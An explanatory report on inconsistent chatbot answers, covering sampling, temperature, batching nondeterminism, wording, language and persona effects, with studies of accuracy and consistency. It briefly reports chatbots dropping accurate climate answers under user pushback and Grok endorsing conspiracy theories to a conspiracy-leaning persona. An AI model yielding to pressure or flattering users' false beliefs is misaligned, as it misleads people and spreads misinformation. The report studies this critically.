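# Inconsistent answers from AI chatbots and public concern about misinformation

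## What an inconsistent answer is, and how it differs from a wrong one

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now use them where they once used a search engine. Google says that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, have 2.5 billion users a month, according to *A benchmark for AI to build trust* by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so two people who ask it the same question can get different answers. If those answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong.

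Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, put 270 real users' questions about digital security to five AI models, ten times each. One question was whether HTTPS, the encrypted connection behind web addresses that begin with "https", makes a site safe. One answer from Anthropic's Claude 4.7 listed two guarantees, that HTTPS encrypts the traffic and that it validates the site's domain. Another answer from the same model gave encryption as the only guarantee. The two answers cannot both be right, and the first is better because the browser also checks a certificate that ties the server to the domain name in the address. Yet both scored 9 or more out of 10 for quality from AI models grading against a checklist, and anyone who read only one of them would have had no reason to doubt it.

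The program behind a chatbot is a large language model, or LLM. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and then tune it to answer questions. It builds each answer a word or so at a time rather than looking it up in a table of facts. The choice of each word usually involves some randomness, which is one reason why asking the same question twice can produce different answers.

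Many chatbots add retrieval: the software fetches web pages or documents and gives them to the model before it answers. This helps a good deal. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that models with web search reached 60 to 84% accuracy on a Google test, significantly better than the same models managed from internal knowledge alone. But a model can also misreport the page in front of it. On the part of the test that measured faithfulness to a supplied document, scores ran from 62 to 74%. (These were models of the Claude 4 Sonnet generation, now well behind the leaders.)

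A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a fact, quotation or source that the chatbot made up and presents as real. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, about a rumour that Keir Starmer had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK. Grok correctly said there was no ban, but falsely claimed that Mamdani had said the UK had "lost its moral compass". Misinformation is a wider term for any false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Much of what chatbots get wrong comes from an existing source. In the same trial, one Gemini model claimed that King Charles III had intervened in London's affairs and cited links to fake news articles as evidence.

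Accuracy is the share of answers that match the facts, and it can be high. Stanford HAI's *Reading today's headlines through AI* describes a February 2026 test in which the best of six chatbots got 95.6% of multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC news right. Consistency means giving materially the same answer to the same question across runs, wordings, users or dates. It can be measured without knowing the right answer, so it takes much less work to check than accuracy, but it is also much easier to over-interpret.

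### A change of phrasing and a change of answer

Two answers from an LLM are inconsistent if a reader who relied on one would believe or do something different from a reader who relied on the other. Differences in wording alone don't count, since two answers rarely match word for word. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of a project that puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day, examines whether a chatbot gives "materially the same answer". Most of the difficulty is in deciding which differences are material.

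The HTTPS answers differ materially because they contradict each other. A harder case from Kim and colleagues concerns file permissions on Linux, which control who may read or change a file. Google's Gemini 3.1 recommended the same defaults in two runs, but only one of the answers also recommended stricter settings for private data. The answers don't contradict each other, and both scored 9 or higher, but a reader who follows the stricter advice ends up with better-protected files. Kim and colleagues call this a difference in specificity. It seems right to separate this from contradiction, which proves that something is false, because here the difference shows only that one answer left something out.

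Software can compare answers at scale, though imperfectly. For each question, Kim and colleagues extracted the sentences that addressed the point at issue, paired the ten answers in all 45 possible ways, and used a language model to score how far each answer in a pair entails the other (how far one must be true if the other is). They counted a question as consistently answered if the average score exceeded 0.5. By that measure, each of the five models answered between 89.6% and 97.4% of the questions consistently.

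Those percentages are less reassuring than they look. If agreeing pairs scored 1 and contradictory pairs 0, a question with seven "yes" answers and three "no" answers would have 21 conflicting pairs out of 45. Its average would be 24/45, or 0.53, and it would pass as consistent. Real scores are messier, and an answer that only adds a detail can also lower the average. Still, the measure picks out questions on which a model's answers mostly support one another, and some of those may get a contradictory answer every few runs.

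### Where the differences arise

The simplest kind of inconsistency occurs between runs, when someone asks the same question again and gets a different answer. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence struggles to consistently evaluate scientific facts*, describes a study in the *Rutgers Business Review* that asked ChatGPT to judge scientific statements. Over ten identical prompts, ChatGPT gave consistent results in only about 73% of cases, according to SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT was asked the same question 10 times the answers kept changing*. Consistency depends heavily on the model. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, repeated multiple-choice questions ten times and found that small models typically answered 50 to 80% of them consistently, even with the randomness turned down. Medium-sized models were much more consistent.

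Answers also vary with the wording of the question and with the user who asks it, and these two effects are hard to separate in ordinary use. *An AI odyssey part 2 prompting peril* (2026) describes two colleagues who wanted to know whether a programmer could make OpenAI's models do more reasoning before they answer. One asked ChatGPT and got a no. The other asked essentially the same question and got a yes, with the name of the programming interface to use. The slightly different wording could have caused this, as could chance or any differences in the users' stored personal instructions and earlier chats. Two answers are not enough to tell which was responsible.

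Answers can also change with the date on which a question is asked. After Full Fact published its article on the Mamdani rumour, it asked Grok the same question again. The made-up remark was gone, but the answer now included the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

Different products can disagree too. Shown an AI-generated picture of an "anti-Reform" rally in Wigan, Grok identified it as real, Gemini 3.1 Pro as the back of a bus, and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. All three were wrong, so disagreement between chatbots does not mean that one of them is right. Both companies that replied to Full Fact objected to the method. OpenAI said the trial used a developer's connection, and links to social media posts instead of the image files. Google called the Gemini models out of date and said its own website debunked the same claims on a retest. These are fair objections to treating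 the trial as a measure of what the public sees, but the answers still contradict each other.

Finally, a chatbot can change its answer within one conversation because the user objects, without any new facts. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reports that researchers backed by UNESCO and University College London found that all 15 models they tested gave up accurate answers about climate change after users pushed back. Unlike in the other cases, the user sees both answers. But the user has also pushed for the change, and may well take it for a correction.

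### When a changed answer is legitimate

Two answers contradict each other only if they answer the same question about the same time and place. If the fact has changed, the answer should change too. A chatbot that gives last year's benefit rate as the current one every day for ten weeks is consistent but wrong. Full Fact found chatbots that presented outdated information as current or failed to account for changes to a policy or figure.

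The question may also be ambiguous. The answer to what a prescription costs "in the UK" depends on which part of the UK the person means, because England charges many patients and Wales does not. A chatbot might give the English rule in one run and the Welsh rule in another, and both answers would be correct for the country they describe. When Full Fact's testers asked questions of this type, several models made a related mistake by presenting the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

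Answers can also differ because experts disagree. Researchers dispute how much voter identification rules reduce turnout, so one answer may rely on studies that find a drop and another on studies that find none. Neither answer is made up, but a reader who sees only one comes away thinking the question is settled.

The answers in these cases all leave out a condition. An answer can stay the same from run to run and still be right if it includes its date, the country whose rules it describes, or the fact that researchers disagree. So a change between two defensible answers doesn't prove that either is false, but it often suggests that both left out something the reader needed.

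### Right and wrong, stable and unstable

With the legitimate changes set aside, four combinations remain. The table takes the position of a user who has one answer on the screen.

| | The answer on the screen is right | The answer on the screen is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent: asking again gives the same answer | The user can rely on it, though repetition alone cannot show this. | Asking again gives the same false answer. Two Gemini models called a fake image of Earth from the Artemis II mission real, both before and after a fact check appeared. |
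| Inconsistent: asking again may give a different answer | The user was lucky. Another run might have been wrong, as with the Claude answer that listed both guarantees of HTTPS. | The user was unlucky. Another run might expose the error, as with the Claude answer that listed encryption alone. |

A second answer can move a user out of the bottom row by revealing a conflict, but it cannot distinguish between the two cells of the top row. Disagreement between runs shows that at least one answer is wrong, so it sets a maximum for accuracy but no minimum. If ten answers to a yes-or-no question split seven to three, either 70% or 30% of them are right. If the question has many possible answers, the share could be 70%, 30% or zero. If all ten agree, they are either all right or all wrong, so agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is correct.

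A model can be consistent and still often give poor answers. Meta's Llama 4 was the most consistent of the five models that Kim and colleagues tested, but its answers were the worst. Its ten answers to each question were consistent with one another on 97.4% of the questions, but their average quality reached 7 out of 10, the mark for a good answer, on only 47%. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 was almost exactly as consistent (97.0%) but reached that mark on 98%, so consistency alone would not have distinguished the two models. The quality score penalises help with harmful requests as well as factual errors, but factual errors were the most common fault in the low-scoring answers.

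Older chatbots showed the split from both sides. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids*, *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025), 

a test on Japan's licensing examination for dietitians, found that ChatGPT and one mode of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tended to give the same answer in every session whether it was correct or not. Another Bing mode had high overall accuracy but did not give the correct answer reliably from one attempt to the next.

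Repeating a question also won't reveal a chatbot's steady bias toward one answer. In the *Rutgers Business Review* study, ChatGPT was right 80% of the time in 2025. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so ChatGPT covered 30 of the 50 points between chance and a perfect score, or 60%. It was weak on false statements, which it correctly labelled as false only 16.4% of the time, according to SciTechDaily. A chatbot that answered "true" to everything would get every false statement wrong and still be completely consistent.

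Agreement between answers is still a clue that they are correct, but it is weakest on hard questions, where users most need one. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), which studied LLMs that carry out tasks in several steps, found that systems which took much the same steps on every run were more often correct overall. On the hardest questions the pattern reversed. Of 61 cases in which a model behaved consistently on a hard question, 52 were marked wrong. About 30% of those were correct answers in an unexpected form, which leaves roughly 36 genuine errors. The high error rate is partly built in, because "hard" meant that the models mostly failed the question, but the failures could have varied from run to run, and in these cases they were consistent.

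### Why a single user rarely sees the conflict

On a web forum, other members can see a bad answer and dispute it. A conversation with a chatbot is private and one-to-one, as Kim and colleagues point out, and the model produces the answer on demand with no community to review it. The screen doesn't show what another run would have produced. The two colleagues who got a no and a yes from ChatGPT found out only because they were working on the same problem and happened to compare answers.

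Asking a chatbot the same question twice is only a limited check on its answer. If a chatbot answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 70% of runs, and the runs are independent, a user who asks once has a 30% chance of getting a wrong answer. A user who asks twice has a 42% chance of getting conflicting answers (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), a 49% chance of getting two right answers, and a 9% chance of getting the same wrong answer twice. In the last case, the user is probably more confident in the wrong answer than after asking once.

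## Why the same question can get a different answer each time

An LLM writes an answer one token at a time. A token is a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and a model's vocabulary usually holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. At each step the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token at random according to those probabilities, a step called sampling. It then adds the token to the text, and the process repeats. Sampling probably explains much of the difference between runs, but two runs can differ even with sampling switched off.

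### From scores to a sampled word

The probability of picking token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

where zᵢ is the token's score, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary. The exponential function makes all the values positive, and dividing by the sum makes them add up to 1.

Suppose a user asks a yes-or-no question, the model gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1, and every other token has a negligible chance. At a temperature of 1, the probability of "yes" is e²/(e² + e¹), or 0.73. A temperature of 0.5 doubles both scores, so the gap between them grows from 1 to 2 and the probability of "yes" rises to 0.88. The chance that two runs give different answers, in either order, is 2 × 0.73 × 0.27, or 39%, at the higher temperature and 2 × 0.88 × 0.12, or 21%, at the lower one.

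| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Two runs disagree | Ten runs all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 47% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.73 | 39% | 4% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 21% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 4% | 83% |

Lowering the temperature favours whichever answer has the highest score, whether or not it is right. If the correct answer here is "no", the model is wrong 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at 0.5. So a lower temperature can make a chatbot more consistent but less accurate.

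The gap between the scores matters as much as the temperature. With a gap of 5 instead of 1, all ten runs at a temperature of 1 would agree more than 90% of the time. This may be why some models are much more consistent than others at the same temperature. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers asked models to predict how survey respondents would answer, and repeated each request ten times at a temperature of 0.2. They scored agreement from 0, the level expected by chance, to 1, perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both survey questions. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other.

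Unlikely choices also turn up eventually. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer asks for a refund and the model can look up the order, pass the case to a person, ask a question or deny the request. With the scores chosen for the example, the model would deny about one request in fifty (1.9%) at a temperature of 1, and 7.9% at a temperature of 2. Each token also depends on the ones before it, so one unusual choice near the start can change everything after it. For example, an answer that opens with "Yes" will usually go on to argue for yes.

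Developers could avoid this by always taking the token with the highest score, but Hydari and Iqbal note that the resulting text can become repetitive.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee the same text

The formula is undefined at a temperature of zero because it would divide by zero, so software usually picks the highest-scoring token every time at that setting. The same question can still get different answers, even though the choice is no longer random, because the scores change slightly from run to run.

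The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1000 + 4, it gets 1004, rounds that to 1000, and ends up at 1000 again after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then 1008, which it rounds to 1010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model performs an enormous number of additions for each token.

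The order of the additions varies because a server processes many users' requests in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2026) illustrates this with the sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When the server has only one request, it splits the sum between two processors and computes (a + b) + (c + d). When it has four requests, there is enough work to give each processor whole sums, so it computes a + b + c + d from left to right. The final digits of a user's scores can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. This usually doesn't change which token is chosen, but if the top two tokens are almost tied, it can swap them, and the two answers then diverge.

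*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, traced the problem to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. Many engineers had blamed the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish their work, but the company pointed out that a graphics chip repeating one matrix multiplication a thousand times gives exactly the same result each time. A server that received an identical set of requests would also produce the same output. In practice that set changes, and no single user can see or control it.

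To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". Both are true, since Queens is part of New York City. The lab counted distinct texts, not distinct claims, so the figure of 80 is a poor guide to how often the model would contradict itself.

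The company fixed this by making the server add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the fix. Some tuning cut that to 42 seconds, which is still about 60% longer than with the standard software.

Later work has reduced the slowdown but not eliminated it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, a program for running LLMs on servers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead of that version at about 34%. Zhao and colleagues measured much larger slowdowns, with the number of requests a server could handle falling by up to 74%. Their method pads each batch to a fixed size during the word-by-word stage, and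 it handled 15 to 324% more requests than the original fix. It guarantees identical text only while the model, hardware and software all stay the same.

*LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed repeatable output slowed the whole batch by 56%, including other people's requests. The researchers suggest that this may be why companies use repeatable output mostly for debugging, so public chatbots may not provide it. In most conversations, though, sampling probably matters much more than rounding, because it can change a token even when the scores are far apart.

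### What users of the public websites get

On a public website, sampling and rounding combine with web search and any routing or experiments the company is running. *Ask Again* (Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer, 2026) measured the total effect in July 2026. The researchers sent 200 questions that called for a list to the websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and the AI search engine Perplexity. They asked each question 50 times per site from each of two countries, for 60,000 requests in all. Two answers to the same question on the same site listed a different first item 32% of the time.

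Busch-Geertsema and colleagues collected each set of 50 answers within minutes, so the passage of time, which matters in Full Fact's daily questioning, explains little of the variation within a set. Differences in the search results don't explain most of it either. Pairs of ChatGPT answers that used the same search query and cited the same websites had an average similarity of only 0.82, on a scale where 1 means two lists have the same items in the same order. The researchers could not separate the remaining causes because they saw only what the chatbots' websites displayed.

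Asking many times does not always show which item a chatbot gives most often. Eight runs were almost always enough to identify an item with a clear lead, but when the top two were within ten percentage points of each other, even 25 runs identified the more frequent one only about 60% of the time.

A question about good board games has no single right answer, so a different first item is not necessarily an error. Lists for objective questions were noticeably more stable than lists for subjective ones. Questions with only two possible answers help show how often a chatbot contradicts itself.

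### 719 hypotheses, ten times each

In *Unstable Intelligence*, published in the *Rutgers Business Review*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether 719 hypotheses from 127 marketing and management journal articles were true or false, repeating the identical prompt ten times for each. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the result reported in the article, and found that ChatGPT answered "true" far too often. Accuracy rose from 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 to 80% with GPT-5 mini, a small model, in mid-2025.

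The study's best-known consistency figure, 73% (72.9% in the paper), is the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT got right all ten times. SciTechDaily reported it as the share of cases with consistent results, and Petrova as the share with identical answers on all ten attempts, but it excludes the 13.9% of hypotheses that ChatGPT got wrong all ten times. With those included, ChatGPT gave ten identical answers on 86.8% of hypotheses and changed its answer at least once on only 13.2%. In Washington State University's *AI gets a D*, lead author Mesut Cicek described "several cases" that split five to five, but these can't have been typical.

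The accuracy figure has been misread too. HealthDay (2026) reported that ChatGPT was "only about 60% better than random guessing" and deserved a low D. ChatGPT got 80% of the answers right, and the 60% is that score adjusted for guessing, (80 − 50)/(100 − 50). A school mark of 60% has no such adjustment, so the two are not comparable. A student who got 60% of the answers right on a true-or-false test would have an adjusted score of only 20%.

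In another way the 60% is too generous, because a coin flip is the wrong comparison. ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses in 2025, so its high score must have come mostly from the true ones. Cicek and colleagues do not state what share of the hypotheses, s, were true, but their results imply a minimum. If ChatGPT got every true hypothesis right, its accuracy would be at most s + 0.164 × (1 − s). For that to reach 0.80, s must be at least 0.636/0.836, or 76%.

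A program that answered "true" every time would therefore have scored at least 76% and been perfectly consistent. ChatGPT scored at most half a percentage point higher than that in 2024 and at most four points higher in 2025. If more than 80% of the hypotheses were true, the program would have scored higher than ChatGPT in both years. This is quite possible, since journals tend to publish hypotheses that the data supported. On a test with equal numbers of true and false hypotheses, ChatGPT would have scored at most 58% in 2025, the average of 100% on the true ones and 16.4% on the false ones.

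Cicek and colleagues describe their adjusted figure of 60% as Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement beyond chance. But kappa normally accounts for how often each side answers "true", and a model that nearly always answers "true" will often agree by chance with a list of mostly true statements. Calculated that way, kappa is no more than 0.23.

These results don't reflect well on ChatGPT, but the task was unusual. It had to predict the result of a business study from the wording of the hypothesis, and a human expert might not do well at that either. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the published results may be wrong. Their study is better evidence of how consistently a chatbot answers a repeated question than of how often it is right on ordinary questions.

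### Many errors are stable

The observed results were very different from what would be expected if ChatGPT had an 80% chance of being right on each run, independent of the other runs and the same for every hypothesis. All ten answers would then have agreed only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107), and ten wrong answers in a row would almost never have happened.

| Correct answers out of ten | ChatGPT, 2024 | ChatGPT, 2025 | Expected if every run were independent and 80% accurate |
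|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.3% | 72.9% | 10.7% |
| 4 to 9 | 13.3% | 9.2% | 89.2% |
| 1 to 3 | 6.5% | 4.0% | 0.1% |
| 0 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 0.00001% |

The 80% average combines very different results for different hypotheses. ChatGPT was almost always right on most of them and almost always wrong on a substantial minority. In the formula, the wrong answer sometimes scores so much higher than the alternatives that sampling almost never picks anything else.

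In 2025, 20% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. About 70% of those wrong answers were on the 13.9% of hypotheses that it got wrong all ten times. On the 13.2% of hypotheses where its answer changed, it was right 54% of the time, barely better than a coin flip.

Asking the same question again therefore reveals only some of a chatbot's errors. If runs were independent and each 80% accurate, two runs would conflict 32% of the time, so asking twice would reveal many errors. In the actual data, two runs conflicted on at most about 7% of hypotheses, even though 20% of answers were wrong. Voting over repeated answers would also leave most of these errors in place.

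The newer model also improved unevenly. The share of hypotheses on which ChatGPT changed its answer fell from 19.8% to 13.2%, but the share it always got wrong stayed at 13.9%. Scores on individual hypotheses correlated strongly between the two years (0.77), which suggests that the newer model repeated many of the older one's mistakes. A user who judged progress by consistency would have missed these remaining errors.

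Average scores can also hide instability. ChatGPT's accuracy in 2025 stayed between 78 and 81% in each of the ten rounds, although its answer to about one hypothesis in eight changed at some point. Changes from right to wrong roughly cancelled changes from wrong to right. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), models took an exam on a project-management method five times, and their overall scores moved by only 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points between runs. That makes the ranking of the models fairly trustworthy, but it doesn't show how many individual answers changed.

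### Consistency in security advice

Kim and colleagues put security questions to five newer models and got what look like much better results. The share of questions answered consistently was about 97% for Llama 4 and GPT 5.5, 94.4% for Gemini 3.1, 92.2% for Claude 4.7 and 89.6% for Qwen 3. The researchers left every model at its default settings. For the three commercial models, these included web search and extra reasoning before the answer, so the test was fairly close to ordinary use.

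Much of the gap between these figures and ChatGPT's 73% comes from different definitions of consistency. Counting questions that ChatGPT got wrong every time as consistent raises the 73% to 86.8%. Kim and colleagues also use a looser test, which a seven-to-three split can pass. By that test, ChatGPT's 2025 figure would be higher still, because only nearly even splits would count as inconsistent. It could well fall within the range of the newer models.

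The types of question differ too. Security advice is open-ended, so answers can differ in what they leave out as well as contradict each other. In one example from Kim and colleagues, a user asked for the top tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, for finding security flaws for a reward. One answer included two programs that search code for leaked passwords and keys, and the other included none. Neither list was false, so a true-or-false test can't detect the difference. Comparing whole answers does detect it, but may not distinguish it from a contradiction.

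Stable errors probably occur here as well. Llama 4, which gave the worst answers overall, was consistent on all 30 questions in each of four categories. One category was the rules of online platforms, where factual errors were especially common among the five models' low-scoring answers.

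## How wording, language, user identity and pushback change the answer

Two people who want to know the same thing rarely type the same words. They may write in different languages, and the chatbot may have stored different details about each of them. One may object to the answer while the other accepts it. Any of these differences can change what the chatbot says, because an LLM calculates its scores for the next token from everything in its input, including the question, any saved details about the user and the conversation so far.

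Turning down the temperature doesn't help with this. In the earlier yes-or-no example, "yes" had a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1. If another phrasing lowers the score of "yes" to 0.5, the chance of a yes at a temperature of 1 falls from 73% to 38%. At a temperature of zero, the new phrasing changes the answer from yes to no every time.

### Wording

Learning to predict the next word does not make an LLM treat sentences with the same meaning alike, so a common phrasing may favour the right answer more strongly than an unusual one. Developers then tune the model on many kinds of instruction, and some training directly rewards stable answers, but *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, reports that tuned models still do worse on valid phrasings missing from their training. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) notes that even a minor rephrasing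 can push a model towards a different number or reverse its choice between two things it is comparing.

Researchers found well before the current chatbots that rewording a question could change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes early tests in which Gan and Ng saw accuracy drop on paraphrased reading-comprehension questions, and Elazar and colleagues found that language models often answered paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. In the best-known result, Sclar and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts and saw accuracy move by as much as 76 percentage points. Mizrahi and colleagues ran 6.5 million test items on 20 models and found that paraphrasing could change which model scored highest.

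Some of those large effects came from the way researchers marked the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models six tests, each with 12 versions of the instructions. Traditional automatic marking looks for an answer in a fixed form, so it can mark a correct answer wrong if the model phrases it differently. With this kind of marking, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on one set of science questions ranged from 25 to 90%, depending on the instructions. When another language model judged the meaning of the answers instead, the standard deviation across the 12 versions fell from 28 percentage points to half a point. Hua and colleagues concluded that sensitivity to wording may be more a fault of the tests than of the models.

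That conclusion holds for average scores, but their own data show that answers to individual questions were less stable. To check the automatic judge, they had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 versions. The verdict was the same every time on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, the model was right with some instructions and wrong with others, and this share was 48% on the hardest science test. One odd answer out of twelve is enough to put a question in this group, so most of these questions may have been fairly stable, but a user who happens to use the wrong phrasing still gets a wrong answer.

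Faghih and colleagues measured the same thing more directly. They had a model paraphrase factual and mathematical questions from four tests. They kept only paraphrases that shared less than 80% of their words with the original and passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. People reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions meant exactly the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases. The researchers then put the questions to 13 models with random sampling switched off.

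Average accuracy typically fell by no more than five percentage points. GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the test, went from 38.3% to 37.4% on obscure factual questions and from 94.0% to 89.7% on school mathematics. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. For some models, up to 47% of questions received conflicting grades across their paraphrases, and for up to 23%, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade.

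Some of those changes were between a wrong answer and no answer, which is much less worrying than a change between right and wrong. On the factual questions, graders could also record that the model had not attempted an answer. GPT-3.5's grade changed on 21.8% of the obscure factual questions, but the model was right on only 9.1% of them in the original wording and 6.8% by majority vote. At most 15.9% of the questions can therefore have moved into or out of the "correct" group, so at least 5.9% must have moved between a wrong answer and no answer.

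Most of these models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are probably more consistent. But paraphrases written by a model may understate the problem. *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests that they may be easier to answer because they standardise the language. Real users make typing mistakes, and in that study typos and changed spacing lowered even the largest models' accuracy by several points.

*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, provides a more ordinary example. Utah's mail ballots ask for a four-digit identification number, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without one by checking the signature. When the researchers asked six chatbots directly about this rule, in English and Spanish, 10 of the 12 answers mentioned the signature check. When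 they asked three broader questions about voting by mail, 9 of the 36 answers mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the signature check.

Answers to a broad question and a narrow one should differ somewhat, because the questions aren't paraphrases of each other. But a voter who has never heard of the number can't ask about it. Five answers mentioned the requirement without saying that the ballot could still count.

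### User identity

A chatbot can pick up details about a user from earlier chats, a saved profile or a remark such as "I'm a nurse". These details become part of the input and affect the scores just as the words of the question do.

Much of this variation is useful. A nurse and a ten-year-old need different explanations of how a vaccine works, and a voter in Utah needs Utah's rules. Variation becomes a problem when the answers contradict each other on the facts. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether each answer would still be true if another user read it. The child's explanation is still true when the nurse reads it, though it leaves a lot out, and Utah's rules are still true of Utah when a Texan reads them. But if a chatbot tells one user that a vaccine is safe and another that it isn't, both answers can't be true.

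Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency AI*, built a benchmark to test whether models give different facts to different people. They took 100 invented people, or personas, from an Nvidia dataset based on US census data. Each persona had a sex, age, education, occupation and other background details. The researchers added each description to a request for five facts about a topic, and did this for 15 topics and 19 models, making 28,500 requests in all.

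To compare the answers, they used software that turns a text into a long list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two lists, u and v, is

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two answers is the cosine of the angle between the vectors that represent them, and it equals 1 when the vectors point in exactly the same direction. With 100 personas, each topic has 4,950 pairs of answers, and a model's score is the average similarity over all pairs and topics.

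The scores ranged from 0.79 for Mixtral 8x7B, a small model from the French company Mistral, to 0.91 for xAI's Grok 3, with a mean of 0.87. Newer or larger models did not reliably do better. Grok 3 scored higher than Grok 4, and Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku scored higher than the company's much larger Claude Opus 4.1. Scores varied about as much by topic as by model. Answers about the job market were the least alike (0.79), and answers about G7 leaders were the most alike (0.90).

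It's hard to say how much of this comes from the user's identity. Banyas and colleagues left the temperature at its default, so some of the difference between two personas is the ordinary difference between two runs. A hundred requests from the same persona would not have scored 1 either, and only the gap between that score and the score across personas would show the effect of identity. Two users who get different facts about the job market have also not necessarily read anything false, because there are thousands of true ones to select from. The G7 has only seven member countries, so answers about its membership have much less room to vary.

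The measure can also miss a real contradiction, because this kind of software often rates two sentences as very similar when they differ only by the word "not". Some low scores also reflect problems other than factual inconsistency. Mixtral scored 0.55 on US crime statistics, the lowest result of all, partly because many of its responses were error messages.

Google's small Gemma 3 model told one persona that the share of older Americans in the labour force was "rising steadily". It told another that the share had dropped significantly during the Covid-19 pandemic and had since been recovering. The two answers conflict, and nothing about either user could justify the difference. However, it could have been chance, since each persona asked only once.

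A test by the campaign group Global Witness gives stronger grounds for concern because one of its two personas had conventional scientific beliefs and the other leaned towards conspiracy theories. Neither told the chatbot what they thought about climate change. Grok endorsed conspiracy theories to the conspiracy-leaning persona and offered to make that user's social media posts more outrageous, according to Radio Free (2025). The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* reports that ChatGPT also answered the two personas inconsistently. Two personas are a small sample, but encouraging a user's mistaken beliefs is not a useful way to tailor answers.

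### Language

A question in Spanish shares almost no tokens with the same question in English. The answer depends on how much good training text exists in the language of the question, because a model doesn't necessarily work out its answer in one language and translate it. Web search can add another difference if the model searches less often, or finds less, in one of the languages.

De la Fuente and colleagues tested this in June 2026, before the US midterm elections. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten states and put them to six chatbots in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 answers. Fifteen of the 20 were ordinary voter questions, such as those about registration and identification. The other five were leading questions based on false or misleading claims, for instance about voting by noncitizens. The researchers used each company's free consumer models, with web search on and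 no earlier conversation.

Seven analysts checked the answers to the ordinary questions against official information. They marked an answer as incomplete if its main point was right but a voter who followed it could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected. They rated 71% of the English answers accurate and complete, but only 55% of the Spanish ones.

| Chatbot model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
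|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Google Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | less than 65% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 66% | about 56% |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | about 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 40% |
| Meta Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

Most of the 16-point gap between English and Spanish came from omissions. Outdated or inaccurate answers rose from 12% in English to 18% in Spanish, which accounts for about six points. The rest came from answers that were accurate but left out a deadline, an exception or an accepted form of identification. The Spanish answers were about as long as the English ones, or longer, so shorter answers don't explain the omissions. Literal translation also blurred the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

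Some errors were serious regardless of language. Muse Spark twice gave the election date as November 4 instead of November 3. Several answers suggested that anyone could return another voter's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

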